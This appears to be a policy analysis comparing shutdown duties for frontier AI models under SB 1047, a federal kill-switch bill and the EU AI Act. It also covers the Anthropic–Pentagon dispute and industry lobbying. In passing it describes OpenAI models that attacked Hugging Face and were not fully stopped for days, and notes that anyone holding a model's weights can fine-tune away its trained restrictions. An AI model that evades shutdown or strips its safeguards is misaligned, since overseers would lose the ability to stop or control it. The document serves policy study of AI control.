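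The bill did require courts to disregard the boundaries between affiliated companies if the companies had structured themselves to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and those boundaries would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages. A developer would therefore have gained little by moving its servers to a subsidiary and disclaiming control.

Several of the bill's other duties did not depend on whether the developer controlled the model. Before releasing a model, a developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause a critical harm, and its tests had to consider how other people might modify the model. It could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable. A developer that gave others its weights would not have needed the ability to shut down their copies, but it could still have broken the law by giving them the weights.

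The U.S. House of Representatives bill has no control test. It covers a company that "operates a covered technology or operates a system that incorporates such technology" if the company also offers the technology to others and earned $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", where "of" could mean that the company developed the technology or that it operates it.

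The difference matters most for a developer that publishes a model's weights and also sells a hosted version. If "of" refers to what the company developed, the company would need a way to stop every downloaded copy. Since nobody can do that, the bill would in effect ban it from publishing the weights. A court would probably prefer the other meaning, because the bill defines covered companies by what they operate and the sponsors have announced no such ban. The Secretary of Homeland Security could also settle the question when updating the definitions.

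The EU AI Act places most duties on the provider, and someone other than the original developer can become one. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or gives a system that wasn't high-risk a new purpose that makes it so. This applies regardless of how much computing power is involved.

Under an indicative threshold in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, that is about 6.7 × 10^25. SB 1047 would have made the company a developer at 3 × 10^25 operations, or 15 percent of that model's training compute, if the modification also cost more than $10 million.

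Developers often keep the amount of computing power used in training secret. If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original model's figure, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of the 10^25 operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For this model, that would be a twentieth of the threshold that applies when the figure is known. But someone who strips out a model's safeguards needs only a tiny fraction of even that lower amount, and so would not normally become its provider. The threshold is based on the computing power used for a modification rather than the danger it creates, although the word "indicative" leaves the Commission some room to treat a small but dangerous change differently.

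### Copies on the developer's or a cloud company's servers

The simplest case is a model that the developer runs as its own service, because the developer can stop it. SB 1047 would require the developer to have that ability, as would the federal bill for developers above its revenue threshold. The EU Act requires a stop function only if the service is a high-risk system.

When a cloud company holds a model's weights and resells access, SB 1047 would probably not have required anyone to be able to shut down that copy. The federal bill would close this gap for the largest resellers. A cloud company that runs a covered model and sells access through its own interface meets the first two conditions, so only the revenue threshold could exclude it. The bill counts gross revenue, which normally includes money the reseller passes on to the developer. A company that sold $600 million of access and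 paid 80 percent of it to the developer would keep $120 million but still exceed the threshold. It might argue that it is only the developer's sales agent, in which case accounting rules could let it record just its commission as revenue.

The threshold also applies to each corporate group separately. Five unrelated cloud companies could each earn $400 million from selling access to the same model, $2 billion in total, and none would have to be able to shut it down. The developer of a proprietary model could at least end their licences, but companies hosting an open-weight model might not need a licence that the developer could withdraw.

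The phrase "operates a system that incorporates such technology" extends the bill to companies that never hold the model's weights, such as the maker of a coding assistant that sends requests to a developer's servers. Monique Bhargava, a Reed Smith lawyer interviewed by TechTarget, reads the bill as covering developers and the first companies to build systems on their models, but not ordinary business users. She expects most of the burden to fall on developers, because companies that build on a model can only add to the controls it already has.

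Bhargava's point reveals a problem in the bill's drafting, which requires the same four capabilities of every covered company. The maker of the coding assistant could close its users' accounts, but it could not stop inference on servers that another company runs. The implementing rule would need to assign each requirement to the company that can meet it.

A developer can easily stop a customer's fine-tuned copy if it stays on the developer's servers. The bank in the earlier example, which spent $200,000 fine-tuning a $150 million model to review loan applications, would have had no duty under SB 1047. It would also have none under the federal bill, because it does not sell access to the model. The federal bill would instead make the developer responsible for the bank's copy, since the developer still operates it.

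Under the EU rules, the bank would not become the provider of the model, because its fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the original training compute. But assessing individuals' creditworthiness is a listed high-risk use. If the bank builds its own program to do this, it is the provider of a high-risk system, and under the current timetable that program will need a stop function and event logs from December 2027. The bank can stop its own program without the help of the model's developer.

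### Copies on a customer's isolated network

If the bank ran the weights on its own machines with no outside connection, the developer would neither control nor operate that copy. On the most likely readings, neither American text would then require anyone to be able to shut that copy down. The EU duties would still apply to the bank because they depend on what the system does, not where it runs.

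Defence and intelligence agencies are among the customers most likely to want such an arrangement, and the laws bind them least. The EU Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. SB 1047 would not have applied where it conflicted with a federal contract, although it would still have covered a commercial version of the same model. SB 1047 also defined a "person" to include only non-governmental organisations, so an agency that fine-tuned a model on a large scale would not have become a developer.

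Court filings in a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, contain an unusually detailed account of a vendor's position in such a case. The department had used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited using the models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to lift either restriction, Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. The department argued in a memorandum that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" its model or alter its behaviour during military operations.

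The evidence in the case contradicts that claim. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the department has deployed it. It cannot see the department's prompts either. To change the model, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the cloud providers and the department test before use.

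Claude Gov has a safeguard that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the safeguard cannot intervene. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes block it. Anthropic's two restrictions on the department were contractual, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them.

This evidence came from Anthropic, which had a reason to tell a worried customer that it had no kill switch. The government had just as strong a reason to disprove the claim, but its lawyer did not dispute it at a hearing in March. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that the lawyer argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with future updates. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic repeated the claim in a filing to the federal appeals court in Washington.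 The filings describe only Anthropic's arrangement, and another vendor could deliver its model with a technical lock.

In August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. On 25 September, the appeals court voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different statute. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports the majority's holding that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation, within the meaning of the statute, by training it to refuse certain tasks. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as finding that the department "reasonably feared" further such manipulation.

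On these accounts, the appeals court relied on what a vendor can do before delivery and did not find that Anthropic had a remote switch. The decision may not be final. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree.

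If the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered Anthropic to stop Claude on a defence network, the company could only pass the request on to the Pentagon or its contractor, which would be able to carry it out. When President Trump told agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's products, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and Homeland Security's leaders ordered firewall blocks. The Pentagon gave its components 180 days to remove the products. Because that was a procurement decision, it is weak evidence of how fast the Pentagon could act in an emergency, but it suggests how long a large customer may need to replace a model it depends on.

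### Published, stolen and foreign copies

The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that SB 1047 required no shutdown capability for published copies of a model held by other people. The federal bill would not cover a developer that only publishes weights, because such a developer offers no hosted access. The bill would cover a large company that sells access to the published model, even if that company did not help develop it.

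The EU exempts providers that publish general-purpose models under a free and open licence from preparing some of the usual technical documentation, unless the model has systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines also deny this exemption to licences that forbid commercial use or restrict large users. A separate exemption for open-source systems excludes high-risk ones. The developer of an open frontier model therefore still has to assess risks and report serious incidents. If the Commission ordered a recall, however, the developer could stop offering the model for download but could not remove the copies other people already had.

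California's November report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable, according to Al Bayan. California's shutdown power would therefore work best before a model is published.

A thief who runs a stolen model can stop it but will ignore any duty to do so, so the relevant duties are those that apply before the theft. SB 1047 would have required reasonable cybersecurity protections before training began, and Article 55 requires providers to protect models with systemic risk. After a theft, the copy is most likely to be stopped if the thief rents servers from a company willing to shut them off. The company would first have to recognise the model, and a simple fingerprint of the file would not be enough because the thief could defeat it by changing a single number in the weights.

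When a copy runs abroad, who operates it matters more than where the server is. If an American developer runs its model in a data centre in Singapore, it can shut the model down from California, and neither American text exempts foreign servers. If a Singaporean company runs the copy under licence, the developer is in the same position as with any other licensee, except that a local court or government might also forbid the shutdown. A foreign developer with no American business or assets could ignore an American order. The US government could then act only against companies within its reach, such as an American cloud company that hosts the model.

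The EU Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that put a model or system on the EU market. It also covers foreign providers and deployers of AI systems whose output people use in the EU. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution, but another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the Commission's guidelines treat the second company as the model's provider. The second company would then owe duties on a model it did not train and may know little about.

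The table assumes that the companies and models meet the size thresholds. The EU duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

| Where the copy runs | SB 1047: who had to be able to stop it | AI Kill Switch Act: who would have to | EU AI Act: who has duties | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Developer | Developer for the model; provider and deployer for a high-risk system | Developer |
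| Cloud company that holds the weights | Probably nobody | Cloud company | The same | Cloud company; developer only if the arrangement allows it |
| Customer's fine-tuned copy on the developer's servers | Developer, though the text was flawed | Developer | Developer for the model; often the customer for a high-risk system | Developer; the customer can stop using it |
| Customer's isolated network | Probably nobody | Probably nobody | The same, except for purely military or national security use | Customer |
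| Published weights | Nobody, for other people's copies | Large companies that sell access | Developer for the model; whoever builds or uses a high-risk system | Each holder, for its own copy |
| Stolen weights | Nobody | Nobody likely to comply | Developer, for security and incident reports | Thief, or the thief's cloud company |
| Copy abroad | Developer, if it controlled the copy | Whoever operates it commercially, if American authorities can reach them | Whoever supplies the EU market; users of systems whose output reaches the EU | Operator |

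### Substitutes for direct control

A developer that cannot shut down a customer's copy of its model can use the licence to require the customer to shut it down on notice, keep logs, report incidents and impose the same terms on its own customers. These terms work when the customer cooperates and knows something is wrong. They do not reveal a breach that the customer hides, and they do not bind anyone who steals the model. A customer with enough bargaining power can refuse them, as the Pentagon did. SB 1047 would also have voided contract terms that shifted the developer's own liability to customers in exchange for access.

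Duties on cloud companies and other operators of computing clusters can reach copies of a model that no contract covers. If a thief or a malicious user of an open-weight model rents servers from an operator, the operator can cut the power without anyone else's cooperation. But it has to know which customer to cut off, and privacy terms or encryption may prevent it from seeing what customers are running. SB 1047's cluster duty would also have missed most small hosts, because a single server with eight chips can run many large models. No duty on cloud companies affects a copy on the user's own hardware.

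An expiring licence can work without a connection to the developer. The software checks a signed file containing an end date, both before it starts the model and at intervals afterwards, and the customer must import a new file before the old one expires. The developer stops the copy by declining to renew the licence. If a danger were discovered at a random point in a 90-day licence, the copy could keep running for 45 days on average and for up to 90. A weekly licence would reduce the average to three and a half days, but a missed renewal could then disable a hospital's system. A customer that can extract the weights can also avoid the check by running them in other software, and one that controls the computer's clock may be able to turn back the date.

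Hardware can strengthen control over models that other parties run. Some AI chips can already keep weights encrypted in memory and release them only to approved software, so the customer can use the model without holding a readable copy. Researchers have also proposed chips that stop working, or slow down, unless they receive a fresh authorisation. Encryption can protect a licensed copy and make theft harder, but once a readable copy has leaked, it will run on any ordinary chip. Chips that require authorisation could in principle stop stolen and published copies as well, but only on new chips with the feature, and these would take years to replace the chips already in use. A flaw in either mechanism could let attackers switch off somebody else's systems.

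Restrictions trained into the model are present in every copy and work without a connection or a licence file. They can stop some misuse on an isolated network, but the developer cannot adjust them after delivery if it discovers a new danger. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the restrictions by fine-tuning.

None of these substitutes would have reliably let Anthropic stop Claude on a defence network within hours. The closest would have been a very short licence that the department agreed to keep renewing, but the department had already objected to depending on its supplier during operations.

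### Whether the duties reward giving up control

Customers pay extra for isolation because it keeps their data private and guarantees that nobody else can cut off the service. Duties that cover only the copies a developer controls could make isolation more attractive. A company that sells hosted access has to build and maintain a shutdown mechanism, may have to report incidents and may receive a government order, but these obligations mostly don't apply to copies that customers run from weights it has delivered. Running its own copy also protects a customer from a shutdown order aimed at somebody else's misuse.

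The Anthropic dispute is the best evidence that some customers think this way. Hegseth told the company that the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it, and the department's memorandum treated a supplier's say in operations as a security risk. If the appeals court's ruling stands, a vendor that builds a remote switch into a defence product might be excluded for that reason. The federal bill would require some of the same vendors to maintain such switches for their commercial services. However, the department is an unusual customer, and the dispute was over restrictions on use, not a statutory shutdown duty.

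The effect would probably not be large. Developers keep their weights secret because the weights are their most valuable asset, and every copy on a customer's premises increases the risk of theft. Hosting also lets them charge for each use and replace old models quickly. A shutdown mechanism costs little compared with the revenue of the companies these bills would cover, and most developers need one anyway to deal with abuse. Under the federal bill, a developer would stay covered as long as it sold large amounts of hosted access to anyone, so moving a few customers to isolated networks would save it very little.

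The demand for contractual stop powers that Bhargava describes partly supports this view. But those customers want to control shutdown themselves, because they cannot switch off a system that runs outside their premises. Isolation would give them that control. Her account therefore supports requiring suppliers to provide a stop function, but it offers less evidence on whether customers would accept one that the supplier or the government could use against them.

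No law in force imposes a shutdown duty on frontier developers, so no one can yet directly measure how such a duty affects whether they give up control of their models. The incentive to give up control also depends on the rest of the law. SB 1047 would have offset it, because its duty of reasonable care applied whether or not the developer kept control. The federal bill has no such duty, so it gives developers the most reason to give up control. The EU Act falls between the two, because providers of open models with systemic risk keep their Article 55 duties, but the Code of Practice's commitment to secure the weights ends once they are public.

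A bank that runs its own isolated copy of a model can turn it off faster than a distant supplier could, provided that its staff notice the problem and know what to do, so isolation is not always more dangerous. Legislators could remove much of the incentive to isolate models by requiring developers to deliver a frontier model's weights only to customers who commit to maintaining a tested stop procedure, keeping logs and reporting incidents. They could also put those duties on the customer directly, as the EU does for high-risk systems. Neither approach would work for published weights, because the decision to publish is the last effective point of control.

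## How industry opposed the requirements, and what changed

Opponents' best argument against SB 1047's shutdown duty was that the bill, as it stood in the spring of 2024, arguably required developers to stop copies of their models on other people's computers. Legislators largely fixed this in June. Opponents kept campaigning until Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September, but mostly over liability, enforcement and whether a state should regulate frontier AI at all. In their letters on the bill, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asked legislators to remove the developer's shutdown duty.

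### The campaign against SB 1047

The California Chamber of Commerce set out early and detailed objections in a letter dated 8 May, written for ten business groups and published by SIIA (2024), a software trade association. The groups complained that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and answer for uses they could not control, which would discourage open-source releases. They also objected to the parallel shutdown duty on computing clusters, partly because the owner of the machines and the owner of the software running them could both be said to "operate" the same cluster. Most of the letter dealt with other matters, including vague standards, certification under penalty of perjury, fines of up to 30 percent of a model's development cost, a new state agency and conflict with federal policy.

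By mid-June, 19 groups had registered opposition to the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Some, such as the Flasher Barricade Association, had no obvious connection with AI, and no major AI developer was listed under its own name. The bill's supporters included the large trade union SEIU California, the safety research group Redwood Research and several AI startups. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, offered its support if legislators amended the bill.

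Large developers then joined the opposition directly. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a June letter in which Meta objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". According to Government Technology, Meta also complained that developers could be liable for how others used their models. Nathan Calvin, speaking for one of the bill's sponsors, replied that a company that imposes a severe risk on the public without good justification should take responsibility for the consequences. Microsoft and Google also sent lengthy letters, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

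Startups and their investors were the most vocal opponents. Chris Lengerich, founder of the startup Context Fund, told Bloomberg Law that developers could not reasonably swear, under penalty of perjury, to the capabilities of a model they had not yet trained (*AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, 2024). Senator Wiener accused the startup incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz of making "inaccurate, inflammatory statements" about the bill (Fortune, 2024).

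Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered him on 2 August in a letter with a section on the "kill switch". The firm argued that the duty covered models outside the developer's control and that hackers could exploit a shutdown mechanism. Some of its other claims were weak. It argued that the bill would affect startups because several had raised more than $100 million, but the bill's threshold was the cost of the computing power used to train a single model. The firm also claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way. In fact, the bill's definition of a developer included only those who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one with a very large amount of computing power.

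In a letter of 21 August, OpenAI (2024) argued that frontier AI raises questions of national security and competitiveness that only the federal government should handle, and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. OpenAI did not mention the shutdown duty. Wiener responded that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was nearly true, as OpenAI objected to state agencies enforcing the safety protocols but not to what the protocols had to contain.

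Some Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), they acknowledged that the August amendments had improved it but still saw "substantial problems". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged Newsom to veto the bill.

### Anthropic's conditional support

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as written but would if legislators made a list of changes. It agreed that frontier developers should publish a safety protocol, but wanted each company to decide what to put in it. Under its proposed changes, the state could have acted before any harm occurred only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe.

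These changes would have weakened the shutdown duty while leaving its wording intact. A developer with no way to stop its model could have avoided any penalty until a catastrophe was imminent, unless it had promised one in its protocol. Anthropic also wanted to delete the section on computing clusters, which it said duplicated federal rules on identifying customers. Deleting that section would also have removed the cloud companies' shutdown duty, which Anthropic did not discuss in its letter.

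Legislators accepted many of Anthropic's requests in August. They dropped the planned state agency and limited enforcement before harm occurs, but kept the cluster rules and the 72-hour deadline for incident reports. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this. Its remaining concerns included audits, injunctions and reporting deadlines. Later that month Elon Musk, whose company xAI also develops frontier models, said California should probably pass the bill.

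Anthropic wanted to leave the details to companies mainly because, it argued, the science of AI safety was too young for fixed rules. But it expected that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices were better established. That period began in August 2026, so this objection is weakening on Anthropic's own timetable.

| Letter | Position on the developer's shutdown duty | Main objections to the rest of the bill |
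|---|---|---|
| Ten business groups, 8 May 2024 | Opposed, because it would discourage open-source releases | Liability, penalties, vague standards, a new state agency, conflict with federal policy |
| Anthropic, 23 July | Not mentioned | Enforcement before harm, a new state agency, rules for cloud companies |
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2 August | Opposed, because it would cover models outside the developer's control and make models vulnerable to hackers | Effect on startups, perjury, liability, vagueness, constitutionality |
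| OpenAI, 21 August | Not mentioned | State instead of federal regulation, loss of talent |
| Anthropic, 21 August | Not mentioned | Audits, injunctions, reporting deadlines |

### Who asked for the control condition

The amendment that limited the shutdown duty to copies "controlled by a developer" followed pressure from open-source developers and the Chamber of Commerce's coalition. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, had complained in an open letter that companies have little or no control over a model once someone else downloads it. Wiener met startup founders and held a town hall on 30 May. By 7 June he had promised to exempt open-source models from the shutdown duty, according to Bloomberg Law.

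In his draft of 5 June, he tried to keep that promise by excluding copies under standard licences. The Chamber replied that the exclusions were hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient". In its analysis of 18 June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted this complaint and proposed the control condition in response, without crediting any outside group with the wording. Anthropic sent its letter five weeks later, so the letter cannot have prompted the change.

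Andreessen Horowitz then pointed out in a letter that the June text did not apply the condition to the covered model itself, and the 22 August version corrected this. The letter may have prompted the correction, but the timing alone does not prove it.

Few of the bill's opponents changed their minds as a result. The AI Alliance was still warning of "undue burdens" on open-source development while Newsom was considering a veto.

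### Would the duty deter open-weight releases?

This objection was reasonable against the April draft, because no developer can shut down copies that other people have downloaded. After the June amendment, it applied to a different part of the bill. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, an article from July 2024, explains that Meta would have needed the ability to shut down only the copies it controlled. Meta's bigger problem was the duty to provide reasonable assurance that neither its model nor versions fine-tuned by others would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Meta could train its Llama models to refuse to help with a cyberattack, but it couldn't stop somebody from removing that training. A cautious lawyer might have advised the company not to publish the weights.

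The bill threatened future models. Meta had trained its largest model at the time with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, 38 percent of the bill's threshold. Some supporters accepted that the bill might block later releases. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, told Understanding AI that any releases it blocked should have been stopped. Whether he was right depends on how dangerous the models are, and is a separate question from whether developers should be able to shut down the copies they run themselves.

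Opponents could raise the objection again over the AI Kill Switch Act, because its wording might cover downloaded copies of a model that the developer also hosts. Congress could avoid this by limiting the requirement to copies the developer controls, as SB 1047 did.

### Would customers build on a model that could disappear?

Andreessen Horowitz warned that startups might "suddenly lose access" to a model if the Attorney General obtained a shutdown order. Customers of hosted models already run this risk, because the developer can withdraw a model itself, including for commercial reasons. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone in June 2026, although no shutdown law existed. Requiring these developers to be able to stop a model therefore adds very little to the risk.

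The duty could make the service more reliable for most customers. A company that can quickly suspend one account or disable one capability has less reason to cut off everyone. This would only work if the law required selective controls, as the federal bill does and SB 1047 did not.

The objection is stronger against a government power to order a shutdown, which does create a new risk for customers. Under the federal bill, an order could arrive without warning and would have no end date. A business can prepare by testing its product with another supplier's model, but one that depends on a fine-tuned model may need weeks to switch. Legislators can reduce the risk by requiring that orders be narrow and expire unless officials renew them, and that customers get notice when there is time.

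### Could governments or hackers abuse it?

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls a mandatory kill switch for any communications technology "extraordinarily dangerous" if officials abuse it, and raises concerns about free speech. Reason compares the bill with a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which failed partly because of similar fears. The comparison is imperfect because a person who loses access to one company's model can usually use another. But a very large number of people now use a few models to find information and write, so an order against one of those models could still restrict a great deal of speech.

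The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over restrictions on its models gives this objection more weight than it had in 2024. In a similar dispute, an administration could threaten a shutdown order to pressure a developer. The dispute also shows that the government can pressure a company heavily without a kill switch law, so rejecting the bill would not remove the danger.

Fear of abuse is the best argument against letting an official order a shutdown without going to court. It justifies a clear standard of evidence, a prompt hearing and an automatic expiry date, all of which the federal bill lacks. It is not an argument against SB 1047's main duty, because no California official could have ordered a shutdown without a court order.

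Andreessen Horowitz's comparison with a backdoor in encryption is less persuasive. Misusing a shutdown mechanism causes an outage but doesn't expose private data the way an encryption backdoor can. The Assembly committee had also explained that developers could put the capability in the hardware without changing the model's code. Operators need a way to stop their servers even if the law doesn't require one, and an intruder with enough access could already use it.

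A single control that stops every copy would still be an attractive target for attackers, especially if hospitals depended on the model. The developer could require two people to approve a full shutdown, though this would cause some delay. The risk is a reason to design the mechanism carefully and not to give the government a remote switch. Neither the federal bill nor California's recommendations propose such a switch.

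### Would companies do only the minimum?

Thierer also argues that a legal requirement would create "a sort of false baseline of safety" and that companies would do only what it required "as opposed to competing on safety". This is a reason against having any requirement only if companies would do better without one. OpenAI had no legal duty to be able to stop the models that attacked Hugging Face, and it took ten days after its internal alert to shut down the last version it found. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic said that some developers still had no safety policy and that others were vague about theirs, so a minimum standard would at least have improved the weakest companies.

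The argument is stronger when a company can comply without an effective shutdown mechanism. The federal bill sets no time limit for a shutdown and requires no test before an emergency, so a company could comply with a mechanism that was slow or missed some copies, and then claim that the government had approved it. California's proposed periodic tests would make that harder, provided the state raised the standard as models became more capable.

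The Reason article also cites commercial drones as a warning, saying that China came to dominate the market while the United States spent years on approvals and paperwork. But a shutdown duty does not require a company to wait for approval before it releases a model. The company has to build, test and maintain the mechanism, and the cost is small for companies above the federal bill's $500 million revenue threshold. Thierer is right that American law does not govern Chinese systems, but being able to stop an American model is useful whatever Chinese developers do.

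### Can companies already do it?

Supporters of SB 1047 defended the bill on the premise that developers already did what it required, though the same premise could suggest that the law was unnecessary. The Assembly committee described the bill's risk assessments as broadly in line with procedures that developers already claimed to follow. If developers can also already shut down their models, complying with a shutdown requirement should cost them little, so it is hard to argue that the requirement is both redundant and excessively burdensome.

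The claim is only partly true. Developers can normally close accounts and stop serving customers, but when OpenAI shut down a model family after the July breach, it at first missed a version that was still in use. Legislators should therefore ask companies to demonstrate their shutdown capability, which should be easy for any company that already has it.

Thierer also thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use the federal bill immediately against a cyber intrusion. He is probably right, judging by the July breach. That attack ended about a week before OpenAI connected it to its own models, so any order would have come too late. A company that can stop its own agents at the first serious alert has a much better chance of preventing harm than an official who must first learn of the attack, consult two colleagues and issue an order.

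### SB 53 and the delay in Europe

The shutdown duty was lost when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, although none of his reasons for the veto concerned it. SB 53 replaced the bill in 2025. Jefferson Public Radio calls it a compromise that requires transparency instead of imposing regulatory control. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI was more guarded, and in August 2025 it wrote to Newsom asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

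SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, the period Anthropic had requested in July 2024 in place of SB 1047's 72 hours. Anthropic had argued that a shorter deadline would distract the people responding to the incident, though its request may not have caused the change. California's November 2026 recommendations would shorten the limit to 48 hours.

European companies asked for more time instead of a different rule. In July 2025 the chief executives of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the AI Act's main obligations. They did not single out the stop function or the logging rules, but a pause would have delayed both. The EU later postponed the duties for high-risk systems in listed areas by 16 months. The postponement alone does not prove that lobbying succeeded, because the lack of finished standards was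 also a real obstacle.

### The push for a federal override

In 2024, the trade associations and OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. That August, Wiener pointed out in reply that Congress had passed almost no major technology legislation for decades, apart from its law on TikTok (Safe & Secure AI, 2024). More than two years later, Congress still has not passed a law on frontier AI safety.

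Supporters of overriding state AI laws have tried to block them before agreeing on a federal replacement. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many of these laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so blocking one still requires a court ruling or an act of Congress. The latest attempt is the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would bar new state obligations in some areas.

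OpenAI and the trade associations have a good argument for national rules on shutdown. A model's customers are spread across the country, and a developer can't easily shut it down only in California. If two states ordered different measures for the same incident, the company might have to follow the stricter order everywhere. But if Congress overrode state laws without creating a federal shutdown duty, no binding duty would remain. Congress could avoid this by setting a national minimum and overriding only weaker or conflicting state laws, roughly as Representative Trahan now proposes for the FRONTIER Act.

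An override could also do harm if the federal duty were weak. For example, California's recommendations would require a demonstration before an emergency, but the federal bill would not. If Congress passed the bill and barred states from adding to it, California could not require tests to show whether the mechanism works.

### Company positions in 2026

OpenAI changed its position after the Hugging Face breach, calling for mandatory national regulation on 9 September, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). In its 2024 letter, it had also preferred federal policy but praised voluntary commitments and bills to support research and testing. Mandatory national rules could be limited to testing and reporting, so OpenAI's support for them does not imply support for a shutdown duty.

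Three days later, Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development and for outside monitors inside AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would commit to outside monitoring, according to Jefferson Public Radio. California's new laws on outside verifiers do not require companies to use them, so for now companies can choose whether to keep these commitments. Monitors could report that a company was unable to stop a model, but the commitments do not let them stop the model themselves.

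On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company might include a shutdown procedure in its internal controls and ask the auditor to check it, but if it did neither, no regulator could fine it under the accord, and no customer or victim could use the accord to compel a shutdown.

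The companies' published positions show little about whether they would accept a binding shutdown duty. OpenAI and Anthropic took no position on the duty in their 2024 letters, and the state bill that Anthropic later endorsed did not contain one. Their support for outside monitoring in 2026 does not show whether they would accept a shutdown duty either.

Advocacy groups and think tanks have been more explicit about the AI Kill Switch Act. The Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation support it, while Thierer considers it premature after a single incident. Reason quotes no frontier developer for or against the bill. It does quote Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the company that was attacked, who responded by calling for open collaboration and broad access to AI for "every defender, everywhere". His position is compatible with a duty to stop a dangerous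 model, but not with shutdown orders that would take away the tools defenders need.

In California, Wiener welcomed Newsom's September order and said he was glad his 2024 framework was still guiding policy. The November recommendations would go further than SB 1047 by letting the state order a shutdown without a judge's prior approval. Companies that had no objection to SB 1047's shutdown duty could reasonably oppose this new power and still accept a requirement to build and test a shutdown mechanism. If legislators put the power and the requirement in separate clauses, each company would have to say which one it opposes.
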